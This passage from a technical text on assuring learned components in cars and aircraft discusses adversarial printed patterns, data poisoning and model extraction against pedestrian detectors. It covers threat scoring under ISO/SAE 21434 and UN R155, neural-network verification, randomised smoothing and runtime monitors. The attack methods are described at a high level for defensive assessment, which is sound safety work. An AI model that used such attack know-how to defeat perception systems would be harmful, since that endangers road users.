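Next, the team works out attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions that lead to the damage. The printed coat has at least three. The attacker can design the pattern using a public detector, extract the car's own network and design the pattern using that, or download someone else's pattern. An annex to the standard suggests scoring feasibility with points, where more points mean a harder attack. Up to 13 points is high feasibility, 14 to 19 is medium, 20 to 24 is low, and 25 or more is very low. The grades in the table are judgements for the invented car.

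| Factor | Design on a public detector | Design on the extracted network | Download a finished pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | A day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Easy, by buying a car: 1 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
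| **Total** | **10** | **35** | **0** |
| Feasibility | High | Very low | High |
| Risk value, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The rating for the public detector holds only if the pattern also works on the car, and tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that it often won't. The team might reasonably drop that attack path after testing it. If no finished pattern is in circulation, extraction is the only remaining path, and the risk value is 2. Once one expert has spent six months on the car and posted the resulting pattern, the risk value rises to 5, even though the car hasn't changed.

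The points scheme for feasibility also leaves out motive. The coat mainly endangers its wearer, so few people would wear it to cause a crash. A prankster who wants to see cars brake for a picture risks much less.

Finally, the team decides whether to avoid each risk by removing the function, reduce it, share it or retain it. Removing emergency braking would probably kill far more people than the coats could. The team could reduce the risk by adding a radar, or by training on printed patterns if robustness tests confirm the benefit. If it retains the risk, it has to justify this in writing and watch for new patterns. ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no particular technology. The standard's risk values have no unit, so the carmaker can't add a risk value of 5 to the 30 collisions a year it tolerates under ISO 21448.

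### UN Regulation 155 and the assessor's evidence

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires carmakers to assess the risk of attacks before they can sell cars in many countries. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

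Approval has two stages. An authority first audits the carmaker's cyber security management system, which has to cover development, production and the years after production ends. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority or its technical service then examines each vehicle type, checking the documents and testing a vehicle to verify that the carmaker has installed the measures it described. Guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) provide a separate model report for each stage.

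The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker ignored a threat on the regulation's list, left an identified risk without proportionate protection, or tested too little. After approval, the carmaker must keep monitoring registered vehicles and deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe". This obligation matters for the coat because the risk it poses can change suddenly.

However, the authority chooses its tests by sampling, focusing on risks that the carmaker's own assessment rates as high. If the carmaker rates the risk from the coat at only 2, the authority may never test it.

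Whether the regulation covers the coat is also debatable. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a coat does not touch any component. But the carmaker must also consider "other relevant threats" beyond the list. A cautious carmaker would include printed patterns, and an authority could argue for requiring this.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and they must show that they manage the risks their suppliers introduce. If another company trains the detector, the carmaker therefore needs a contract that obliges that company to hand over its evidence.

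For the four kinds of attack, an assessor might see the following.

| Attack | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed inputs | Track tests with printed patterns, with the speed, distance and light | Patterns nobody tried |
| Poisoned data | Records of where each image came from and who labelled it, plus a second labelling of a sample | A few hundred altered images in a million |
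| Tampered model | A signature on the parameters, and a test in which the car rejects a modified file | Theft of the secret key |
| Extraction | A failed attempt by hired testers to read the parameters from a car | An imitation trained on the car's answers |

None of this evidence gives a failure rate. If a detector misses nothing in 300,000 encounters, the carmaker can put an upper bound on its miss rate, but if hired testers fail to break in for three weeks, the assessor learns only that those testers could not do it in that time.

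### Aviation

Aircraft makers use DO-326A/ED-202A to identify threats to an aircraft and its systems, and DO-356A/ED-203A for the methods to do so. EASA recognises both as means of compliance with its security rule for large aeroplanes. The standards use security assurance levels (SALs) instead of the DAL, with SAL 3 for the more severe threats.

The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), written by engineers from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, argues that these documents may help secure a learned component's onboard software but are not enough. They do not protect against poisoned training data or extraction of the model. Poisoning happens on a computer on the ground, possibly years before the aircraft's security measures begin. Software for air traffic management had no equivalent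 security standard.

The association asked the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983, the draft guidelines for machine learning, to cover security in the first issue, and warned that authorities might otherwise be unable to certify applications. In July 2025 the committee approved a subgroup, SG 9, to analyse the gaps and write guidance, though its charter was still in preparation. The committee's August 2025 slides, from SAE International and EUROCAE, list information security as out of scope for the first issue. An applicant who uses that issue will therefore have to make the security argument for the training data separately.

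### The border with insufficiency: a defaced sign

The safety standards mostly leave attacks to other standards. ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats", and the working draft of its next edition, registered in July 2026, keeps the exclusion. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers malicious inputs in about a page, with general countermeasures and a short introduction to attacks on models. Whether a case falls under ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 therefore determines whether its analysis needs a rate or an attack feasibility rating.

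Suppose a teenager sprays paint on a stop sign, and a car that reads signs drives past without stopping. The paint is a triggering condition, and the car has a functional insufficiency. The teenager acted deliberately but without thinking of cars' cameras, so this is not an attack. If the teenager had copied the same marks from a research article in order to fool cars, it would be an attack, even though the camera would record an identical image.

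Engineers designing a car can't know why someone will spray paint on a road sign, but they can ask whether the frequency is measurable. Road authorities can count defaced signs, and Hawkins's traffic-sign dataset already includes sign damage as a feature. If 1 stop sign in 500 carries paint, the engineers can collect examples, measure the miss rate and compare it with the acceptance criterion. This works for paint that people spray for reasons unrelated to the network. The count is useless for marks that somebody has optimised against the network, which the threat analysis has to cover. Engineers should include defaced signs in both the safety and threat analyses, since the same photograph can belong to either.

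An insufficiency can also become an attack once people know about it. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation AAA, reports tests of cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph on a closed course, with a dummy crossing at a right angle. At night, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged "from improved avoidance to complete loss of detection", depending on the car. Road workers wear such clothing to be seen, so this is plainly an insufficiency. But in the worst cars tested, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material hid the dummy from the system, as the printed coat is supposed to hide its wearer, and that result is now public.

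### Security rules written for AI

Two newer European texts deal with attacks that the older standards miss. Help Net Security reports that vendors, integrators and operators can use one of them, ETSI EN 304 223, as a baseline. The standard can ensure that a supplier has thought about where its training images came from, but because it also has to cover chatbots, it can't specify how many printed patterns a pedestrian detector should withstand.

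Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the makers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no threshold, and "where appropriate" leaves much to the assessor.

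The article does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector because the Act treats cars and aircraft separately. Under the Act, the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for them under existing vehicle and aviation laws. Medical devices have their own security requirements.

### One process or two

The strongest reason for a joint process is that safety and security measures can conflict. Suppose the car finds at start-up that the signature on the detector's parameters is invalid. A security engineer would refuse to load them, since someone may have tampered with the model. A safety engineer would object that the car then drives without emergency braking, perhaps only because an update stopped halfway. Keeping the previous signed version in memory solves most of this, but only if someone sees both problems before the design is final. Retraining the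 network to defeat the printed coat causes a similar conflict, because the safety team then has to repeat its tests.

Separate teams may also analyse the same weakness twice, or each assume the other is handling it. Because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and UN Regulation 155 refers to threats to components, it could easily happen that neither team handles the coat.

The argument for keeping safety and security engineering separate is that they rely on different evidence. Safety engineers work with rates, and a joint process would tempt them to invent one for attackers, such as "one coat per 10 million encounters", and add it to the other risks, giving a total that looks precise but is meaningless. The safety evidence for a frozen model stays valid while traffic stays the same, but one published pattern can invalidate the threat analysis in an afternoon. Safety teams also benefit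 from sharing failures widely, whereas a list of patterns that defeat the detector should stay confidential until the cars have a fix.

The road standards treat safety and security as separate processes, but ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 both require companies to maintain communication channels between the two disciplines. This seems right for learned components as well, as long as the teams share a single list of hazards and each sees every retrained network before release. Aviation's committee has also separated the two in time, with security guidance coming later, so there is a risk that developers will have fixed their datasets and training tools before it arrives.

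## Robustness testing and mathematical verification

The safety team and the security team both need to know how the pedestrian detector reacts when its images change, whether through camera noise or a pattern printed on a coat. Robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays correct when its input is disturbed. Agogino and colleagues want evidence of robustness for any learned component in an aircraft, and suggest formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as one source. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists robustness among the main challenges of machine learning.

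### Local robustness

Researchers usually define robustness for one input at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within a chosen distance of x. For safety the label also has to be right, so the condition becomes:

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network, y is the correct output for x, and ε (epsilon) is the radius. If the definition did not include y, a network could count as robust even when its output is wrong. For example, the detector that scores the woman with the pushchair at 0.3 may also give 0.3 to every slightly altered version of the image.

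The double bars stand for a distance, most commonly the largest change in any single value. Researchers call the set of permitted images a ball. A colour image has three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets every value move by up to two brightness levels, which nobody would notice.

### Searching for a counterexample

A tester searches the ball of permitted variations around an image for one that the network gets wrong. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, starts from a random image in the ball and calculates how to change each pixel value to lower the network's score for the correct class. It takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeats. Suites such as AutoAttack combine several such searches so that laboratories can compare results.

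A single counterexample shows that a model is not robust, but failing to find one does not prove that it is, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images.

A failed search for counterexamples can be misleading. An annual contest for verification tools includes a set of 60 problems in which some networks contain counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard searches. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple tool that searched by projected gradient descent found none of these counterexamples, while the overall winner found 45.

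A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the ball contains no counterexample. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny network gives a pedestrian score that depends on one number x, the change in brightness from the original photograph. It runs from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The network has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which replace negative results with zero:

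h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

score = 0.9 − 0.3h₁ − 0.3h₂

The verifier has to show that the score stays at 0.5 or above for every x from −1 to 1.

Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. Over this range, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The score is lowest when both are 1, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. That is below 0.5, so the proof fails, even though no counterexample exists. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, when h₁ is 1 only if x is 1 and h₂ is 1 only if x is −1.

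Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and the score is at least 0.6. If x is 0 or less, h₁ is 0 and the score is again at least 0.6. The two cases cover every x, so the network is robust over the whole range.

The verifier can also bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The verifier can therefore prove that the score is at least 0.6 without splitting. In larger networks the lines are not this exact, so the best current verifiers calculate linear bounds on a graphics processor and split only where the bounds are too loose.

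Each ReLU neuron is either active or outputs zero, so verifying a network with n of them can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become extremely slow in the worst case. In practice, they often had to check both cases for only about 10% of the neurons before bounds on the neurons' values determined the state of the rest.

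### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had calculated the best manoeuvre for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified avionics. They tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

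The developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but a network could still behave incorrectly between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties with their verifier, Reluplex. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. They checked a different property on a single network and found an input that violated it, where the network also disagreed with the original table.

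A network can violate a property without being dangerous, so someone still has to decide whether the property was the right one to require. Katz and colleagues found that one property failed on 35 networks but considered this acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away.

The verifiers have become much faster. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network on one property and ran out of time on four networks. In the 2026 competition, each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, proving 139 and refuting 47.

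### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on seven sets of problems.

| Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
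|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| A simplified YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers under camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many neurons could be either active or inactive within the ball of allowed inputs than on how many parameters the network has. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed. Others change the whole image. The pedestrian detector has only 10 million parameters but is still too difficult to verify. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, yet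 the winner left 77 of their 200 problems undecided.

The YOLO problems are the most similar to the pedestrian detector. The verifier must prove that at least one box still marks the right object after any small change to the image. But the images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and the winning team, which designed these problems, replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. No tool proved any of the problems on the traffic-sign classifiers.

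Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples. The winner received one and another tool received 94. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. The organisers can't easily check the extra 77, because the designers of that set had removed every problem with a known counterexample. A carmaker's verifier could miss an error in the product, so ISO 26262's procedure for tools would apply to it.

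A verifier could instead write out its proof so that a simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests this with a version of the verifier Marabou. That version scaled reasonably to only four of the competition's sets of problems, including ACAS Xu.

A proof also applies only to the network that the verifier checked. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real processors round their results. If the carmaker converts the detector's parameters to 8-bit integers, the engineers have to verify the converted network.

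### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks too large for these tools. The engineers add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy and take the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most likely answer has a probability of at least pA and every other answer has at most pB, the vote stays the same for any change to the image of size less than:

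R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is a straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case that fits these probabilities. If 99% of the noisy copies get the answer "pedestrian", the worst case is a flat boundary between "pedestrian" and a different answer, 2.33 standard deviations from the image. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 2.33 × 0.5, or 1.16. An attacker has to move the image that far before the other answer wins half the votes.

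A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. VGG16 takes 150,528 values per image, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by less than one brightness level out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of √3 (about 1.73), which is outside the guarantee, and a printed coat covers thousands of pixels.

Engineers have to estimate pA from samples. By the rule of three, they need about 300 noisy copies that all get the same answer to claim with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. The guarantee covers only the vote over noisy copies, so the system has to repeat that vote for every image while the car is driving. With 20 copies of each image, the detector would have to process 600 images a second instead of 30, and a vote of only 20 copies can still be wrong.

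*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and speeds up certification almost tenfold. It certifies the correct answer for 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the image, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method. But the calculation uses a linear approximation of the network around each image, so an assessor would want to know how large the approximation error can be.

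Smoothing also needs a network trained on noisy images. In the same comparison, earlier methods without such training reached 10% to 13% at a radius of 0.5, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified robustness with robustness measured under actual attacks. Measured robustness was always higher, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative statistics, but the attacks were designed against a different model, so stronger ones might have narrowed it.

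### Noise, worn sensors and attackers

Random camera noise is the easiest disturbance to assess, because engineers can measure it, add it to recorded encounters and count the missed detections. A proof that the network tolerates changes of up to two brightness levels (2/255) in each pixel value is a poor substitute for this test. Noise with a standard deviation of two levels changes about a third of pixel values by more than that, so the proof does not cover a typical noisy image.

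*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unsafe output when the inputs follow a known distribution. This result is closer to what a safety engineer needs because it is a rate. The method works on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, but a camera image has hundreds of thousands.

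Sensors also degrade through dirt, scratches, poor focus and failing pixels. Corruption suites imitate such effects. The widely used ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and compression, to a standard set of photographs at five strengths each. A carmaker could corrupt its recorded encounters in the same way to measure how much dirt on the windscreen the detector tolerates before it misses people. The result is an average over simulated dirt, so it needs to be checked with real dirt on a real windscreen.

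Neither kind of test gives assurance against an attacker. Suppose a score is the sum of 150,528 pixel values with equally large weights, some positive and some negative. If each value moves up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can make them all add up, which shifts the score about 390 times as far (the square root of 150,528). A detector can therefore pass every noise test and still fail against a much fainter pattern. A proof covers every pattern inside the ball, but an attacker can use one outside it.

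### Fog banks and printed coats

The main objection to all this work is that the changes allowed within a ball around an image do not resemble those caused by fog or a physical attack. Fog changes nearly every pixel by far more than two levels, and a coat worn as an attack completely replaces part of the picture. Enlarging the ball does not help, because at a radius of half the brightness scale, the ball around every photograph contains the same uniform grey image, from which no network could tell what the original showed. The proof also covers only the images that the engineers started from, not the new ones the system will encounter in use.

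One response is to describe the disturbance by a few physical quantities and let only those vary. The indoor object classifiers in the competition must withstand small camera movements, so the verifier uses the range of values that each pixel takes during the movement. The winner proved robustness in 93 of 100 such problems. But some of the movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

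Other problems use a second network that generates images. In one set, the generator turns five numbers into an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether the network under test recovers that distance. A generator for fog could have one input that sets the density. A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can draw, but whether real fog looks like those images is an empirical question, as it is for a simulator.

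The more ambitious approach is to prove the outcome that matters, for instance that two aircraft do not collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried this for the ACAS Xu networks. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they had to run the networks on only a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards second by second from every possible near-collision to check whether a normal encounter could lead to it.

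They found such paths within a minute, and the original networks without rounding also failed from the same starting points. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. The properties proved in 2017 did not rule this out, because each covers a single decision and a collision results from a series of decisions.

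When Bak and Tran limited the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Simulation revealed much less, because 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft that started at different altitudes produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions, so most test campaigns of that size would have found none.

Engineers can also build a system so that it needs less proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a collision-avoidance system with a table that stores the correct advice for selected situations. The system uses the network only if the situation is not in the table.

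These methods suit controllers with a few inputs and known physics. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalent property would be that the car stops for everyone it can stop for. Proving this would require a mathematical definition of how every pedestrian looks to the camera.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Networks usually have to be trained for robustness before anyone can prove much about them, and this training makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained with recent methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

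| Images and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Protecting a network against changes of two brightness levels more than triples the error rate, and a third of the images still have no robustness certificate.

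Part of the shortfall comes from the verifier's time limit. A wider network for the first row reached 85.4% ordinary accuracy but only 60.3% certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of the images after 1,000 seconds each. If all of those were provable, certified accuracy would be 74.6%.

For the pedestrian detector, even a much smaller loss of accuracy would matter. If robust training doubled its miss rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000 night-time encounters, the million cars would miss 300 more people a year, the same increase as in the earlier printed-coat example. The carmaker would be accepting certain harm in ordinary traffic to prevent harm from an attack that may never come, and the proof would not cover attacks using printed coats.

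## Redundancy, runtime monitors and field monitoring

If a carmaker cannot show through tests or proofs that its network alone meets the 1-in-100,000 limit, it can add other components around the network, preferably ones that engineers already know how to assure. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists several patterns: a supervision function can keep the system within fixed limits, a detection mechanism can switch it to an alternative, and diverse channels can compensate for each other's errors. According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the redundancy patterns to road vehicles. Its Annex G covers architectural measures.

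### Limits on the output

In the example car, ordinary code between the network and the brakes could cap braking at 3 m/s² for the first second unless a radar also reports an obstacle. A false detection lasting one second would then slow the car by 11 km/h instead of 29, which gives the lorry driver behind more time to react. Engineers can review and test this code in the usual way, independently of the network.

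If the pedestrian is real and the radar misses them, the cap lengthens the stopping distance from 50 km/h from 16 metres to 24. Uber's test car in Tempe delayed braking for a second out of a similar concern about false alarms. The cap also doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there is then no braking command to limit.

### Switching to a simpler function

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes the switching pattern in detail, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It applies to any "complex function" not developed under accepted aviation practice such as DO-178C, including a learned autopilot. Four parts surround this function, and each needs conventional assurance. An input manager checks the sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values. A safety monitor compares the function's output or the aircraft's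 behaviour with a threshold. If either crosses the threshold, a switch hands control to a recovery function, which keeps the aircraft safe and, if possible, returns it to normal operation.

The threshold has to lie well inside the limit that the aircraft must never cross. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 metres and its learned autopilot makes it descend at 10 metres a second. Detecting that the drone has crossed the threshold and switching to the recovery function takes half a second, during which the drone descends 5 metres. The recovery function needs another 10 metres to stop the descent at 5 m/s², so the threshold has to be at least 65 metres. For a descent at 20 metres a second it would have to be at least 100 metres, but a fixed threshold at that height would interrupt many harmless slow descents. ASTM allows thresholds that vary during flight, and advises designers to specify an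 acceptable false alarm rate.

The arrangement protects the aircraft only where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a recovery function can correct it. For example, a drone with a nearly empty battery may be unable to climb, and then even a perfect monitor does not help. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both detection and recovery are possible, and to use the system only in those conditions. The more serious a failure of the complex function would be, the more rigorously they have to develop the four parts. ASTM also warns designers not to use the method as a substitute for designing the function well.

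The US Air Force uses a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters to prevent crashes into the ground, with the human pilot as the unassured function. The pattern suits this case because a computer can calculate the distance to the ground without a neural network. The pedestrian detector cannot be checked this way, because only another detector can tell whether someone is standing in the road. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, similarly note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks.

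The system also needs a safe fallback. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes fallbacks that stop the vehicle, fallbacks that continue with restrictions, and redundant systems that continue at full performance. Because its driver is already driving, the example car can switch off emergency braking and show a warning, which is acceptable for a short time. A driverless car has to stop somewhere by itself, and *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how the car stops affects how safe the outcome is.

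### Camera and radar together

Instead of requiring the camera to meet the 1-in-100,000 limit alone, the carmaker can add a radar and let the car brake when either reports a pedestrian. Suppose the camera misses 1 night-time encounter in 1,000, and the radar misses 1 in 100 of those that the camera missed:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

The camera and radar together just meet the requirement, although the camera alone misses 100 times as many people as the requirement allows. This holds only if the radar misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, and the radar's miss rate over all encounters may be very different.

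Radar works in the dark, but its software may still miss the same people as the camera. Suppose engineers trained the radar's software on recordings that people had labelled by looking at the camera images. The labellers overlooked many people in dark coats at night, so the software learned to ignore radar echoes from them. The radar could then miss half of the people whom the camera misses, while its overall miss rate stays at 1 in 100.

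| Among 100,000 night-time encounters | Independent misses | Darkness affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 100 | 100 |
| Radar misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both miss | 1 | 50 |

In the right-hand column, the system's failure rate is fifty times what the requirement allows. A million cars would fail to detect 15,000 people a year instead of 300, and about 1,500 of those failures would end in a collision instead of 30. Separate tests of the camera and the radar would give the same results in both columns.

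To show directly that the radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the camera's misses, the engineers need, by the rule of three, about 300 camera misses in which the radar detects the person every time. At 1 camera miss per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing a single detector against the full requirement. If they could assume that the two sensors' misses are independent, they would need only 3,000 encounters without a camera miss, and 300 of those without a radar miss. The assumption thus replaces 99% of the testing, so an assessor should examine it more closely than either test.

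Engineers can also argue for independence by listing causes that could affect both channels, such as shared labels, a shared power supply or a parked van that hides the pedestrian, and removing them or testing for them. They can also stage 300 night crossings in dark coats and check that the radar detects every one. That test costs little and would have exposed the labelling problem, but it covers only causes that somebody has thought of. To find other causes, they could collect camera misses from cars on the road. A fleet of 10,000 cars has 300,000 night-time encounters in a year, but a person whom both sensors miss does not appear in either sensor's output.

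The second channel also makes false braking more likely, because either sensor can now trigger the brakes. Braking only when both sensors detect a person would reduce false braking, but the car would then miss anyone either sensor misses, about 1 person in 90.

Adding more channels of the same kind helps less. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report sponsored by the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, and a flight computer combines the results. The chosen network was trained on simulated images of all lighting conditions, yet its squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the three daytime conditions. If all three channels use this network, all three become less accurate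 at night.

Each channel also has a filter that rejects unusual images. But in their hazard analysis, Paul and colleagues rate both misleading outputs and the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic. If the filters in all three channels rejected night images, the aircraft would have no guidance.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Filters like these are among the many monitors for "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Other monitors try to predict directly whether the network is wrong. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in landing images. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain, another checks simple image properties such as brightness, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network.

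Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did a comparable test with lidar recordings from city driving. Their monitor uses the detector's internal values over several scans to predict whether the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector had missed at least one in 15% of the scans. They tried several settings, since a more sensitive monitor catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

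| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms, as a share of inputs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, most sensitive of three settings | 95% | 76% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, middle setting | 90% | 64% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, least sensitive | 50% | 24% |
| Dario and colleagues, flight conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Dario and colleagues, image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Dario and colleagues, values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
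| Dario and colleagues, all three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected inputs at random would have the same percentage in both columns. By that measure, the monitors for flight conditions and image properties were barely better than chance on the ordinary test images. The image monitor did better when Dario and colleagues degraded the images artificially, but often by rejecting nearly everything. With moderate blur, it caught every error because it rejected every image. Under the heaviest noise, the network failed on 82% of the images and the monitor inside it caught only 6% of those failures, probably because the noise disturbed the monitor too. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

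Results for cameras on the road look better, but *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), which reports them, gives no false alarm rate. Its monitor missed only 3% of the faulty images from one detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and 13% from another. On KITTI, a smaller collection, it missed about 20%. The 3% means little without a false alarm rate, and the paper's other figures imply that about three in ten of the monitor's alarms in that case were false. On KITTI, some of the apparent false alarms were due to objects missing from the labels.

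Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared standard detectors for unfamiliar inputs with a monitor trained to predict when an object detector will miss people. On everyday photographs, the object detector found 64.3% of the people. After images flagged by the trained monitor were discarded, at a false alarm rate of 5%, the object detector found 84.5% of the people in the rest. With three standard detectors for unfamiliar inputs, the figure was about 65%. Even the trained monitor did not transfer well to other kinds of images. With the same threshold, the object detector found 71.4% of the people in the accepted images of bad weather, and far fewer in drawings and paintings.

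False alarms are an even bigger problem when failures are rare. The example car encounters a pedestrian at night every ten hours, and its camera misses 1 in 1,000, so it misses one every 10,000 hours. Even a monitor with one false alarm every ten hours, far better than any in the table, would raise 1,000 false alarms for each missed pedestrian. The car can't brake hard for all of them, and a driver who saw that many warnings would soon ignore them.

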